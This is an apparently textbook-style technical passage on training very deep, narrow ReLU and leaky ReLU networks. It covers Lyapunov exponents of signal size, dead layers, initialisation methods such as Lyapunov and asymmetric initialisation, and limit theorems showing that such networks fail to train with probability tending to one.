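At very small widths, the approximation −C/(4n) is poor, and a ReLU network can lose its signal completely. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, obtained exact results for any fixed width by replacing the ReLU with the leaky ReLU. They consider networks without biases in which every layer has width n and draws its weights from the same distribution. Their law of large numbers states that, with probability 1,

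(1/L) log |y_L| → λ as L → ∞,

where |y_L| is the length of the signal after L layers. The limit λ is the network's Lyapunov exponent, and it is the same for every non-zero input. The signal therefore behaves roughly like exp(λL), vanishing if λ is negative and exploding if it is positive.

By a central limit theorem, log |y_L| is approximately normal, with mean λL and a standard deviation proportional to √L. Both theorems hold for random orthogonal matrices and for independent weights whose densities are bounded, have finite variance and are positive near zero, such as the usual normal and uniform distributions.

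The proof tracks the signal's direction separately from its length. For any positive c, the leaky ReLU satisfies σ(cx) = cσ(x), so the factor by which a layer changes the length depends on the incoming signal's direction but not its length. Because the weights are random, the influence of the starting direction decays exponentially with depth. The logarithms of the factors are therefore close enough to independent for the two classical theorems to apply.

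Without the conditions on the weights, a single exponent may not exist. If all the weights are positive, for example, a positive signal stays positive and passes through every activation unchanged, while a negative signal stays negative and each activation multiplies it by a. The two inputs therefore have different growth rates.

For normal weights with variance v, Kogler and colleagues derive an exact formula:

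λ = ½ log v + I(n, a), where

I(n, a) = ∫₀^∞ {e^(−t) − 2^(−n)[(1 + 2t)^(−1/2) + (1 + 2a²t)^(−1/2)]ⁿ} / (2t) dt.

The exponent is the mean logarithm of a single layer's factor, as in the coin-tossing example. This factor is a sum over n neurons, and the logarithm of a sum is hard to average directly. The identity log x = ∫₀^∞ (e^(−t) − e^(−xt))/t dt replaces the logarithm with exponentials, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The average therefore splits into n identical factors, one per neuron, each equal to the square bracket divided by 2.

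In a wide network, the formula reduces to

λ = ½ log(vn(1 + a²)/2) − C/(4n), with C = (5 − 2a² + 5a⁴)/(1 + a²)²,

plus an error of order 1/n². He initialisation makes the first term zero, which leaves −C/(4n), as in the rough calculation. C is 4.88 for a slope of 0.1 and approaches the ReLU's value of 5 as the slope goes to zero. Orthogonal initialisation with the standard scale factor √(2/(1 + a²)) gives −(C − 2)/(4n). It shrinks the signal more slowly because an orthogonal matrix changes every length by the same factor, leaving the activations as the only source of randomness.

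Kogler and colleagues calculated the exponents below for a slope of 0.1. The signal sizes are exp(100λ), the signal's typical length after 100 layers relative to the input's length.

| Width n | λ, He | Signal after 100 layers | λ, orthogonal | Signal after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | −0.533 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 4 | −0.415 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −0.280 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 | −0.188 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.123 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
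| 10 | −0.145 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.093 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 | −0.040 | 0.02 | −0.024 | 0.09 |
| 128 | −0.010 | 0.38 | −0.006 | 0.56 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.89 | −0.001 | 0.93 |

At width 128, the typical signal shrinks over 100 layers by no more than the ordinary variation between random initializations, which is a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. At width 1,024, the typical signal would take about 5,800 layers to shrink to a thousandth of its original size.

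At width 2, the signal shrinks much faster than the formula −C/(4n) suggests. The exponent is −0.822, while the formula gives −0.61. With probability 1/4, both neurons in a layer lie on the shallow side of the activation, and the layer then multiplies the whole signal by the shallow slope a. Reducing a from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore lowers the exponent at width 2 from −0.822 to −1.435. At width 128, the same change makes almost no difference, because some neurons practically always lie on the steep side.

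### From small signals to small gradients

These theorems are about the forward signal, but in a network without biases the size of the signal also determines a derivative. Near almost any input x, each leaky ReLU multiplies its incoming value by a fixed slope of either 1 or a. The network is then a product of matrices, with no constant term, and that product is its Jacobian J(x). Hence

f(x) = J(x)x.

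If the output is 10⁻³⁶ times as long as the input, the Jacobian shrinks the direction of x by the same factor. Other directions shrink too. With normal weights, the sign of each entry of z is independent of its size, so a small change in any fixed direction is multiplied by factors with the same distribution as those that multiply the signal. Hanin and Nica use this symmetry to treat the Jacobian of a ReLU network as a product of independent random matrices.

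The backward signal therefore shrinks at the same rate λ as the forward one. As with a badly chosen variance, the weight gradients are about the same size in every layer, typically exp(λ(L − 1)). For 100 layers of width 2, that is around 10⁻³⁶. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds away any change smaller than about 10⁻⁷ of a weight, so weights of ordinary size would not change at all, although gradient descent would still move them slightly in exact arithmetic.

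### Setting the exponent to zero

Kogler and colleagues propose choosing the weight variance that makes λ zero, which they call Lyapunov initialisation. For a slope of 0.1, this raises the standard deviation of the weights from 0.995 to 2.263 at width 2, from 0.445 to 0.514 at width 10, and by only 1 per cent at width 128.

Raising the variance until the typical signal is stable makes the mean squared signal explode. At width 2, the mean squared signal grows by a factor of about 5.2 per layer and reaches about 10⁴³ after 60 layers. Rare networks account for nearly all of this growth, but networks with less extreme growth are common enough to matter, since log |y_L| still fluctuates by an amount proportional to √L. Sampled Lyapunov initialisation therefore draws a number of candidates proportional to √L before training and keeps the one whose average output length over the inputs is closest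 to 1.

One of their experiments trained networks with 60 layers of width 2 to fit the polynomial x⁵ + x² − x on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. Each method ran from 100 random starts. The losses below are medians over the best 80, a choice meant to keep a few starts with huge outputs from dominating the results.

| Initialisation | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 7,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
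| Glorot and Bengio | 3.27 | 3.02 | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| He | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Standard orthogonal | 3.20 | 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Lyapunov, normal weights | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Lyapunov, orthogonal | 2.57 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, normal weights | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, orthogonal | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With He initialisation, the loss stayed close to 3.18 throughout. The polynomial's variance on this interval is 3.19, so the networks were at the lowest loss a constant output can reach. Kogler and colleagues attribute the value to a network that outputs zero, but the loss of such a network would be the polynomial's mean square, which is 3.75. One would expect the networks to reach the best constant if the biases start at zero but are free to change. The derivative for the output bias does not pass through any hidden layer,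 so that bias quickly reaches the polynomial's mean of 0.75 while the rest of the network stands still.

A leaky ReLU has no flat part, so its neurons cannot die, and gradients of exactly zero cannot explain the stall. Lost information about the inputs cannot explain it either. Lyapunov initialisation with normal weights is He initialisation with every weight multiplied by the same constant, which changes the length of the signal but not its direction. The angles between the signals from different inputs therefore have the same distribution under both methods. Yet training reached a loss of 0.63 with Lyapunov initialisation and stayed near 3.18 with He initialisation, which leaves the size of the signals and gradients as the cause.

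A stall may not be permanent. The networks with standard orthogonal initialisation started with a typical signal of about 10⁻¹⁴ and were still at the best constant loss after 2,000 steps, but they had reached a loss of 0.61 by 7,000 steps. The networks with He initialisation started with a typical signal of about 4 × 10⁻²² and might also have left the plateau with more training.

Some of the runs apparently did learn, since Kogler and colleagues also list an average test loss of 1.20 for He initialisation. But runs with a median loss of 3.18 must have an average of at least 1.59, so the two figures cannot describe the same runs at the same moment. The best and worst methods are still the same by either measure, with the sampled Lyapunov methods averaging test losses of 0.22 and 0.12.

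Another experiment trained networks with 100 layers of width 10 on MNIST, again with 100 starts per method. All four Lyapunov methods had much higher average accuracy than the three older ones. Runs either did not train at all or generally scored above 85 per cent, and few passed 90 per cent with any method. A better initialisation therefore mainly raised the share of starts that trained. Sampling helped during the first five epochs, but the unsampled versions were ahead later. Many starts failed even though all runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step much as RMSProp does.

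### Where the exponent does not apply

The theorems describe the network before training and don't cover how λ changes as the weights change. They also depend on the leaky ReLU's scaling property, which tanh and the sigmoid lack. In simulations of tanh networks of width 2, Kogler and colleagues found that the logarithm of the signal's size did not approach a normal distribution. Nonzero initial biases also break the scaling, because they add a constant that does not shrink with the signal.

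These theorems also don't cover residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Hanin and Rolnick prove that if the corrections in these networks are small enough to keep the mean squared signal bounded at every depth, the fluctuations stay bounded too, even when the layers are narrow.

The law of large numbers does not apply to the logarithm of the signal in an ordinary ReLU network, because the signal can become exactly zero, which makes its logarithm minus infinity. This happens whenever all n neurons of a layer receive negative values, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ at each layer. In a network of width 2 without biases, a given input's signal survives 100 layers with probability 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

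## Dead layers: parts of a ReLU network that output a constant and cannot be trained

In a narrow ReLU network, every unit in a layer can output exactly zero for a given input. If this happens in one layer for every input, the network outputs a constant, and gradient descent can never make the output depend on the input. The gradient reaching the earlier layers is exactly zero, not just very small, so longer training and more precise arithmetic do not help.

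### Dead neurons, dead layers and dead networks

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and bias b is off for an input if w·y + b is zero or negative, where y is the output of the previous layer. It is dead if it is off for every input the network can receive. A layer is dead if all its neurons are dead, and a network is dead if any of its hidden layers is dead. In *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (2019), Lu, Shin and colleagues call a network "born dead" if it is dead before training starts.

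It is normal for a ReLU neuron to be off for some inputs. A neuron that was on for every input would compute an affine map, so a ReLU network needs neurons that switch off. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that neurons in layers without bypass connections generally ended up on less than half the time. Such neurons still learn from the inputs that turn them on. A whole layer can also be off for some inputs without being dead. For example, a first hidden layer with the neurons max(x, 0) and max(2x, 0) outputs only zeros for every negative x, but its outputs vary with x when x is positive.

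A dead neuron can sometimes revive. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, call a neuron permanently dead if no change in its incoming values could turn it on, and tentatively dead otherwise. For example, a neuron that follows another ReLU layer is permanently dead if its weights and bias are all negative, because its incoming values are never negative. A tentatively dead neuron may revive if training changes the earlier layers, but the gradient can reach those layers only through live neurons in the dead neuron's layer, so if the whole layer is dead, none of its neurons can revive.

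### Why one dead layer stops training

Suppose hidden layer l is dead.

1. Its output yₗ is zero for every input. The next layer therefore computes zₗ₊₁ = bₗ₊₁ whatever the input is, and the network's output is a constant.
2. The slopes of layer l are all zero, so Dₗ = 0 and δₗ = DₗWₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁ = 0. The δ of every earlier layer is a matrix times δₗ, so it is zero too. The derivative for every weight and bias in layers 1 to l is therefore exactly zero.
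3. A gradient step leaves these layers as they were. Layer l is still dead at the next step, and the same argument applies again.

Only layers after layer l can change, and not all of their parameters do. The derivative for a weight in layer l + 1 contains a factor from yₗ, which is zero, so these weights don't change either. If all biases start at zero, every later hidden layer also outputs zero. With the usual convention that the slope of the ReLU at zero is zero, the output bias is then the only parameter in the network that trains.

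Training can therefore never get below the best constant loss, which was 3.5 for the earlier dataset of four examples.

The gradient is zero for each example separately, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent cannot make the layer active again. Momentum and rescaled steps cannot either, because their updates are computed from the same zero gradients. The parameters in layers 1 to l stay fixed if layer l outputs zero for all the training examples, even if it would be active for other inputs.

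The converse also holds at the start of training. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) prove in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* that if a randomly initialised ReLU network is constant over a connected set of inputs, then with probability 1 it has a dead hidden layer. If two inputs produce different values in some layer, a random weight matrix almost never maps the difference to zero, so only the ReLU activation functions can remove it.

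### How likely a network is to start out dead

Consider weights drawn independently from continuous distributions symmetric around zero, as in He initialisation, with zero biases. For a single non-zero input, w·y is as likely to be positive as negative, because w and −w are equally likely. A layer of n neurons therefore switches this input off with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the probability that at least one of the L − 1 hidden layers does so is

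1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(L−1).

This is an upper bound on the probability that the network is dead, since a dead network blocks every input, including this one. The true probability may be lower because a layer that blocks one input may let another through. The bound also holds if the biases are random and symmetric. It does not depend on the variance of the weights, so rescaling them, which fixed the shrinking signals in leaky ReLU networks, does not help prevent dead layers.

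For a lower bound, Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, use layers that are dead whatever they receive. A hidden layer after the first is certain to be dead if all its n² weights and n biases are negative. If the biases are random too, this has probability 2^(−n(n+1)), so the network is dead with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2^(−n(n+1)))^(L−2).

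With zero biases, the exponent is −n² instead. This is only a lower bound because layers with some positive weights can also be dead. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −3 and no bias is dead if its second input is always more than a third of its first.

At width 10, the upper bound reaches 63 per cent at about 1,000 layers (2¹⁰), but the lower bound, with random biases, doesn't reach it until about 10³³ layers (2¹¹⁰). We therefore can't tell from these bounds alone whether a 10,000-layer network of this width is likely to be dead.

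In deep networks, the probability that a network is dead is close to the upper bound. The angles between the signals from different inputs shrink with depth, so a late layer receives nearly the same direction for every input and usually blocks either all of them or none. Rister and Rubin generated random networks with He initialisation, widths of 1 to 15 and up to 256 layers, and passed 1,024 random inputs through them. As depth grew, the share of dead networks approached the upper bound. They also proved that this happens when width and depth grow together, assuming that the signals' variation between inputs, relative to their mean, dies out quickly with depth. They did not see the exponential decay they expected in the simulations, but the bound was still accurate.

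In 2019, Lu and colleagues estimated the probability from a million random initializations of each architecture, using one-dimensional inputs and zero biases. The table compares their results for ten-layer networks with the two bounds, using the zero-bias version of the lower bound to match their setup.

| Width n | Lower bound | Simulation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | about 0.88 | 0.92 |
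| 3 | 0.016 | about 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | over 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | under 0.01 | 0.009 |

The 2018 paper gives slightly higher figures, about 1 per cent at width 10 and over 60 per cent at width 3. Its simulations applied a ReLU to the output also, which adds one more layer that can die.

Both bounds go to 1 as depth grows at fixed width, and several limit theorems start from this result. But a small increase in width can offset a large increase in depth. By Rister and Rubin's formula, n = −log₂(1 − p^(1/(L−1))) neurons per layer are enough to keep a network alive with probability p. For a 99 per cent chance, a width of 14 is enough for 100 hidden layers, and 17 is enough for 1,000.

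Keeping the signal's size stable takes far more width than avoiding dead layers, because the shrinkage depends on L/n, the ratio of depth to width. In a network with 1,000 layers of width 17, the earlier estimate of 5/(4n) per layer means the signal typically shrinks to around 10⁻³² of its original size. Such a network almost certainly has no dead layers, but it would still be practically impossible to train.

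### Networks that collapse in training

The function |x| equals max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), so a ReLU network of width 2 can represent it exactly with two or more layers. In 2018, Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of width 2 to fit this function on the interval from −√3 to √3. With three weight initialisations and eight optimisers, about 90 per cent of the runs collapsed to the function's mean, √3/2. This constant has a mean squared error of 0.25, while the lowest achievable error is 0. In most of the collapsed networks, the output bias equalled the mean and the layers before it contributed nothing, as expected from the zero-gradient argument.

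The 2019 follow-up reports 1,000 training runs with He initialisation and the optimiser Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Of these, 93.6 per cent collapsed, 4.2 per cent fitted only part of the function and 2.2 per cent succeeded. Lu and colleagues attribute 5.6 of the 93.6 percentage points to networks that were alive at the start and died during training. A gradient step can kill a live layer by pushing its weights or biases far enough down, so the probability that a network is dead at initialisation understates the probability that it ends up dead.

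A network that hasn't become constant can still have a higher loss than one that has. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) compares two trained networks of depth 8, one of which had become constant because dead neurons blocked every path from input to output. The constant network had the lower mean squared error.

### Initialisations that keep layers alive

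The probability of 2⁻ⁿ comes from the symmetry of the weights, so Lu and colleagues proposed breaking that symmetry. In their randomised asymmetric initialisation, each neuron after the first layer has one randomly chosen parameter, either an incoming weight or the bias, drawn from a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that favours larger values. The other parameters are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.6/√n, a scale that keeps the mean squared signal from exploding. Because incoming values are never negative, the positive parameter makes each neuron more likely to be on than off.

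This lowers the probability that a network is born dead from about 88 to 22 per cent for 10 layers of width 2, and from about 63 to 3.7 per cent for 20 layers of width 4. The next table gives the share of 1,000 training runs that collapsed.

| Target function | Network | He | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 10 layers, width 2 | 93.6% | 40.3% |
| x·sin(5x) | 10 layers, width 2 | 91.9% | 29.2% |
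| Step at 0, plus 0.2·sin(5x) | 10 layers, width 2 | 93.8% | 32.6% |
| Absolute values of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 20 layers, width 4 | 76.8% | 9.6% |

The share of runs that fitted the absolute value of x rose from 2.2 to 37.3 per cent. But more of the networks that started alive died during training, and these made up 18.3 per cent of all runs. The method also only delays the problem, because the probability that a network is born dead still goes to 1 as depth grows at fixed width. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) reports that a later asymmetric scheme called RAAI made dead layers much rarer but did not eliminate them.

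Rister and Rubin's sign-flipping method passes all the training examples through the network one layer at a time and counts how many of the remaining examples each layer blocks. If a layer blocks more than half, the method reverses the sign of every weight and bias in that layer. A blocked example gave every neuron in the layer a negative value, so after the reversal it gives them all positive values and gets through. At least half of the remaining examples therefore pass each layer, and at least one always reaches the end. This guarantee is weak for deep networks, since halving a million examples 20 times leaves about one, but in simulations far more examples survived than the guarantee requires.

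Chen, Hao and He (2021), in *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, instead redraw the parameters of randomly chosen layers several times before training. On the two-dimensional target from the table, the share of runs that did not collapse rose from 22.9 per cent with He initialisation to 98.9 per cent after eight rounds. On the absolute value of x, it rose from 4.5 to about 40 per cent after five rounds and then stopped improving. Too many rounds are counterproductive because they leave more of the weights positive, and a network with only positive weights would be almost linear.

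Two other standard techniques do not make dead layers rarer. Orthogonal initialisation gives almost the same probability of a dead layer as independent weights, and dropout only switches more neurons off. Large positive initial biases make dead layers rarer, but less so than the asymmetric method, and they may make gradients explode.

Batch normalisation prevents dead layers by shifting and rescaling the values entering each neuron so that they have mean zero and a fixed variance over the current batch. Values with mean zero cannot all be negative, so each neuron is active for at least one example unless all its values are equal. In the 2018 experiments, networks with batch normalisation escaped the collapse and fitted their targets with a small error. In Rister and Rubin's simulations, however, it kept networks alive without raising the share of examples that got through the network.

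### Activations, bypasses and weight decay

A leaky ReLU layer cannot be dead, but it multiplies the gradient by the small slope a when all its neurons are on the shallow side. Some of Kogler and colleagues' leaky ReLU networks eventually reached a lower loss than any constant output can achieve, which a dead network could never do. Rister and Rubin therefore go too far, at least for long training runs, when they suggest that such weak gradients are probably equivalent to zero in practice.

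The GELU, an activation that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input, has no flat part either. Its slope is zero only at one point, near −0.75, but becomes tiny for strongly negative inputs. The slope is about −7 × 10⁻⁶ at −5, and at −15 standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, so a GELU layer could be dead in 32-bit arithmetic but not in exact arithmetic. The sigmoid is similar, with a slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at −20, and both cases are extreme forms of vanishing gradients.

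Other activations can also have dead layers if they are flat on some interval, and the argument of Do and colleagues covers all neurons whose pre-activations stay within such an interval. The constant output need not be zero. For example, min(max(x, 0), 1) equals 1 for every x above 1, so a layer can be stuck with all its outputs at 1. The weights leading out of that layer can then train, but this only changes the constant that the network outputs.

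*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) keeps the ReLU in the forward pass but replaces its slope in the backward pass with a smooth function that is nonzero for negative inputs. A dead layer still outputs zero, but Dₗ is no longer zero, so updates can reach that layer and the ones before it. The zero-gradient argument does not apply because these updates are not the gradient of the loss. The method reduced the rate of collapse on the deep and narrow test networks.

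If a layer inside a block of a residual network dies, the block only adds a constant to its input, but the skip connection still carries the input forward and the gradient back. The rest of the network can therefore still train, which may change the block's input enough to revive the dead layer. Rister and Rubin note that when connections skip layers, the probability of a dead network depends on the shortest path through it rather than its full depth.

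Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, including the weights of a dead layer, where the gradient is zero. If the layer's weights and biases are all negative, they get closer to zero but stay negative, so the layer stays dead. A born-dead network with zero biases also stays dead, even if some of its weights are positive. The biases up to the dead layer stay at zero, so decay multiplies every pre-activation there by a positive factor and leaves its sign unchanged.

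With non-zero biases, a dead neuron can become active again. Suppose a neuron has weight −1 and bias 0.5, and its input is always between 1 and 2. The neuron is dead because its value before the ReLU is always between −1.5 and −0.5. If weight decay shrinks the weights in earlier layers until the input drops below 0.5, the neuron becomes active.

Random noise added directly to the weights can also revive a dead network because, unlike the noise in stochastic gradients, it does not disappear when the gradient is zero. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) simulates training with this noise and a penalty on large weights for ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width 3. The simulations include networks that start out dead, and the paper does not assume that they stay dead.

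## Theorems that very deep networks fail with probability tending to one

Once one layer of a ReLU network dies, the network's loss can never fall below the best constant loss, and each added layer is another that could die. Two papers use this to prove theorems about training. Cheridito and colleagues bound the probability that many independent runs of gradient descent all fail. Do and colleagues allow other optimisers and activation functions, and compare the loss reached with the infimum of the loss for the same architecture.

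### A bound on many restarts

Consider a ReLU network of depth L whose widest hidden layer has n neurons. Its weights and biases start at independent random values. Each has some probability of starting negative, and p is the smallest of these probabilities. If the weights and biases all come from normal or uniform distributions centred on zero, p is 1/2.

Cheridito and colleagues count only dead layers whose parameters are all negative. Each hidden layer after the first starts that way with probability at least p^(n(n+1)), and it then stays that way. For N independent runs, therefore,

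P(all N runs are stuck permanently) ≥ [1 − (1 − p^(n(n+1)))^(L−2)]^N.

With N = 1 and p = 1/2, this is the same as Rister and Rubin's lower bound for a single network with random biases.

In a network with 1,000 layers of width 2 and p = 1/2, each hidden layer after the first has six parameters, which are all negative with probability 1/64. The probability that a random start has no such layer is (63/64)⁹⁹⁸, or about 1 in 6.7 million, so a million restarts all fail with probability at least 0.86. Every 44 extra layers halve a start's chance of having no such layer, so the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with depth. An even chance of at least one start without such a layer requires about 4.6 million restarts at 1,000 layers and 32 trillion at 2,000.

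These numbers are still far too optimistic because they ignore dead layers with some positive weights. Suppose the share of dead networks is close to its upper bound of 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(L−1), as it was in Rister and Rubin's simulations of shallower networks. Then only about one start in 10¹²⁵ is alive at 1,000 layers of width 2, and no feasible number of restarts would help.

The bound on the probability also gives a bound on the error. Cheridito and colleagues measure the error as the average absolute distance from the target function, capped at 1. The expected error is at least the probability that all runs are stuck times the lowest error any constant function can achieve. For example, if the target function is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, the best constant has an error of 0.5, so the expected error after the million runs above is at least 0.43.

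This holds for any rule for choosing among the runs, including one that uses the true risk of every network. Each run may also use a different dataset, of any size, at every step, and the training loss may be any function of the network's outputs. None of these choices can help if the network in every run computes a constant.

The bound also depends on how a fixed number of neurons is divided among the layers. Cheridito and colleagues point out that if every parameter is equally likely to start negative, equal widths minimise the chance of an all-negative layer. Suppose a 100-layer network alternates between widths 1 and 3 instead of having width 2 throughout. A layer with one neuron fed by three has only four parameters, so they are all negative with probability 1/16. The probability that a random initialisation has an all-negative layer is then 0.98, compared with 0.79 for equal widths.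 Hanin and Rolnick also found that equal widths work best, but their reason was the effect on how much the signal's size fluctuates.

### How depth and restarts must grow

To get a limit theorem, Cheridito and colleagues consider a sequence of architectures and fix a number κ between 0 and 1. They prove that the expected error stays at or above κ times the best constant loss, with both capped at 1, if every architecture in the sequence satisfies

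L ≥ |log p|·n(n+1)·p^(−n(n+1)) + 2 and

N ≤ |log κ|·(1 − p^(n(n+1)))^(3−L).

Under the depth condition, the probability that a start has no all-negative layer is less than p^(n(n+1)), the probability that a single layer is all negative. The restart condition then keeps the average number of starts with no all-negative layer below |log κ|, so the probability that every start has an all-negative layer is at least κ.

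For p = 1/2 and width 2, the depth condition requires 269 layers. At that depth, with κ = 1/2, the theorem allows up to 45 restarts. At 1,000 layers it allows about 4.6 million, which agrees with the direct calculation. The depth condition only simplifies the proof of the limit, since the bound on N runs holds for every network with at least three layers.

The number of layers required grows extremely fast with width. The next table gives three depths for p = 1/2. The middle columns count only all-negative layers. The last column gives the depth at which the upper bound on the probability of a dead network reaches one half, so a shallower network of that width has a less than even chance of being dead.

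| Width n | Depth for an even chance of an all-negative layer | Depth required by the limit theorem | Depth at which the upper bound reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 269 | 4 |
| 3 | about 2,800 | about 34,000 | 7 |
| 4 | about 730,000 | about 15 million | 12 |
| 5 | about 740 million | about 22 billion | 23 |
| 10 | about 10³³ | about 10³⁵ | 711 |

The simulation results were close to the upper bound, so the last column is probably the better guide to when networks die in practice. At width 10, the theorem only applies to networks too deep to build.

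At practical widths, even the upper bound is negligible. A network with 1,000 layers of width 50 has a probability below one in a trillion of starting dead. At width 1,000, a network would need at least 10³⁰⁰ layers to have an even chance of starting dead, and the limit theorem would need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. So these theorems give no reason to expect failure in networks of practical size. If a network has hundreds of neurons per layer and its parameters started from distributions symmetric around zero, a failure to train is almost certainly not caused by a layer that was dead at the start.

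### Why the same method can both converge and fail

Cheridito and colleagues also prove that the same procedure succeeds if the limits come in another order. Let V(a, M, N, T) be the expected error for architecture a with M training examples, N restarts and up to T gradient steps. If a → ∞ means that the depth and the smallest hidden width both go to infinity, the two results are

lim_{a→∞} lim_{M,N→∞} sup_T V(a, M, N, T) = 0 and

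inf_N limsup_{a→∞} inf_{M,T} V(a, M, N, T) > 0.

In the first line, the number of restarts grows while the architecture stays fixed, and in the second it is the other way round.

The bound for width 2 and p = 1/2 shows both effects. The table gives the probability that every start has an all-negative layer.

| Depth L | 1 start | 1,000 starts | 1 million starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
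| 500 | 0.9996 | 0.68 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | over 0.999999 | over 0.999999 | over 0.999999 |

The probability goes to 0 along any row as the number of starts grows, and to 1 down any column as the depth grows. Both limits are correct, but the second applies to someone who trains one very deep, narrow network a few times.

The negative result needs only one bad sequence of architectures, because the limit superior is determined by the worst one. The result is therefore consistent with success along sequences where width keeps up with depth. If the initial parameters are uniform on an interval centred on zero, the limit superior is at least the smaller of 1 and the best constant loss, which is the lowest loss a dead network can reach.

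The positive result is weak evidence for gradient descent. It comes from earlier work by Jentzen and Welti and requires a Lipschitz target function, meaning one whose rate of change has a fixed upper limit. All parameters must start uniformly distributed between −c and c, where c is at least 2 and larger than that limit. Few people would initialize a wide network this way, because the signal would explode within a few layers. With c = 2, the weights have variance 4/3, so a ReLU layer of width 100 multiplies the mean squared signal by about 67.

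The theorem still holds because it relies on blind search. A ten-layer network of width 2 with one input and one output has 55 parameters. If c = 2, a random start lands within 0.1 of a particular setting in every parameter with probability 0.05⁵⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷². Many other settings compute the same function, so the chance of success is somewhat better than this, but Cheridito and colleagues describe the convergence as extremely slow. The two limits therefore differ mostly in whether there are enough random starts for one to land near a good setting.

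### Missing the infimum itself

A network stuck at the loss of the best constant function has failed only if its architecture can reach a lower loss. Cheridito and colleagues study a limit in which width goes to infinity, so the architectures can approximate the target function arbitrarily closely. This isn't guaranteed at a fixed width, as the earlier width-1 example showed.

Do and colleagues therefore compare the true risk R with its infimum for the same architecture. If Θₜ denotes the parameters after t steps, their result for a single fixed architecture is

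P(inf_t R(Θₜ) > inf_θ R(θ)) > 0.

This rules out a general guarantee that training succeeds, but the probability of failure may be tiny. For a network with three layers of weights and width 10, the probability of an all-negative second layer is 2⁻¹¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³⁴, which is enough to satisfy the inequality.

Their stronger theorem concerns a sequence of architectures with depths Lₖ and widths nₖ. If depth grows fast enough compared with width, then

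P(inf_t Rₖ(Θₖ,ₜ) > inf_θ Rₖ(θ)) → 1 as k → ∞.

The proof has three steps. First, a layer that starts out dead stays dead, so the network's risk never falls below that of the best constant. Second, some non-constant network of the same architecture has a lower risk than the best constant. Proving this is the new part of the paper. Third, the probability that at least one layer starts out dead goes to 1 along the sequence.

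For ReLU networks and squared error, a short argument explains why a better network always exists. Let c be the mean target, which is the best constant. The first hidden layer can compute a ramp, h(x) = max(w·x − s, 0), in one of its neurons. Since h is never negative, one neuron in each later layer can copy it, so even a network of width 1 can output c + ε(h(x) − E[h(X)]) at any depth. If Y is the target, the risk of this network is

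Var(Y) − 2ε·Cov(h(X), Y) + ε²·Var(h(X)).

If the covariance isn't zero, a small ε with the same sign as the covariance gives a risk below Var(Y), the risk of the best constant. If the covariance were zero for every ramp, Y would be uncorrelated with every continuous function of the input, because sums of ramps can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. That can only happen if the average target is the same for every input.

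When the target is |x| and x is uniform between −√3 and √3, a straight line is no better than a constant, because x and |x| are uncorrelated. But the ramp max(x, 0) has a positive covariance with |x|, and the best choice of ε lowers the risk from 0.25 to 0.20. A ReLU network of any width and depth can therefore reach 0.20 or less, while a dead one stays at 0.25 or more.

The improvement is much larger for the four training examples. All the inputs are non-negative, so a network of width 1 can output the line 0.6 + 1.6x, which has a training loss of 0.3, whereas the best constant output has a loss of 3.5.

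At constant width, the infimum of a ReLU network's loss cannot rise with depth, so the gap between the infimum and the best constant loss is at least as large for deeper networks as for the shallowest in the sequence. A dead network, whose output is constant, therefore misses the infimum by at least a fixed margin, which the limit theorem alone does not show.

Even when the layers are alive, training may not find the better non-constant network that exists. In *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks*, ten trained networks of depth 8 had very similar worst-case errors, although dead neurons had made only some of them constant. The theorems do not cover poor results in networks that stay alive.

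### What "deep enough" means

At bounded width, any growth in depth is enough for the theorem of Do and colleagues. Each layer has at least some fixed chance q of being dead, so the probability that no layer is dead is at most (1 − q)^(L−2), which goes to zero as L grows. Whether depth doubles at each step of the sequence or increases by one layer affects only how quickly failure becomes likely. At width 2 with p = 1/2, the probability of at least one all-negative layer is within a millionth of 1 after about 880 layers.

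If the width nₖ grows too, the depth Lₖ must grow faster than exp(c·nₖ²) for every positive c. The width is squared because a layer of width n has about n² weights that must all have the right sign. A depth of exp(n³) meets this condition, but 100^(n²) doesn't because exp(5n²) grows faster.

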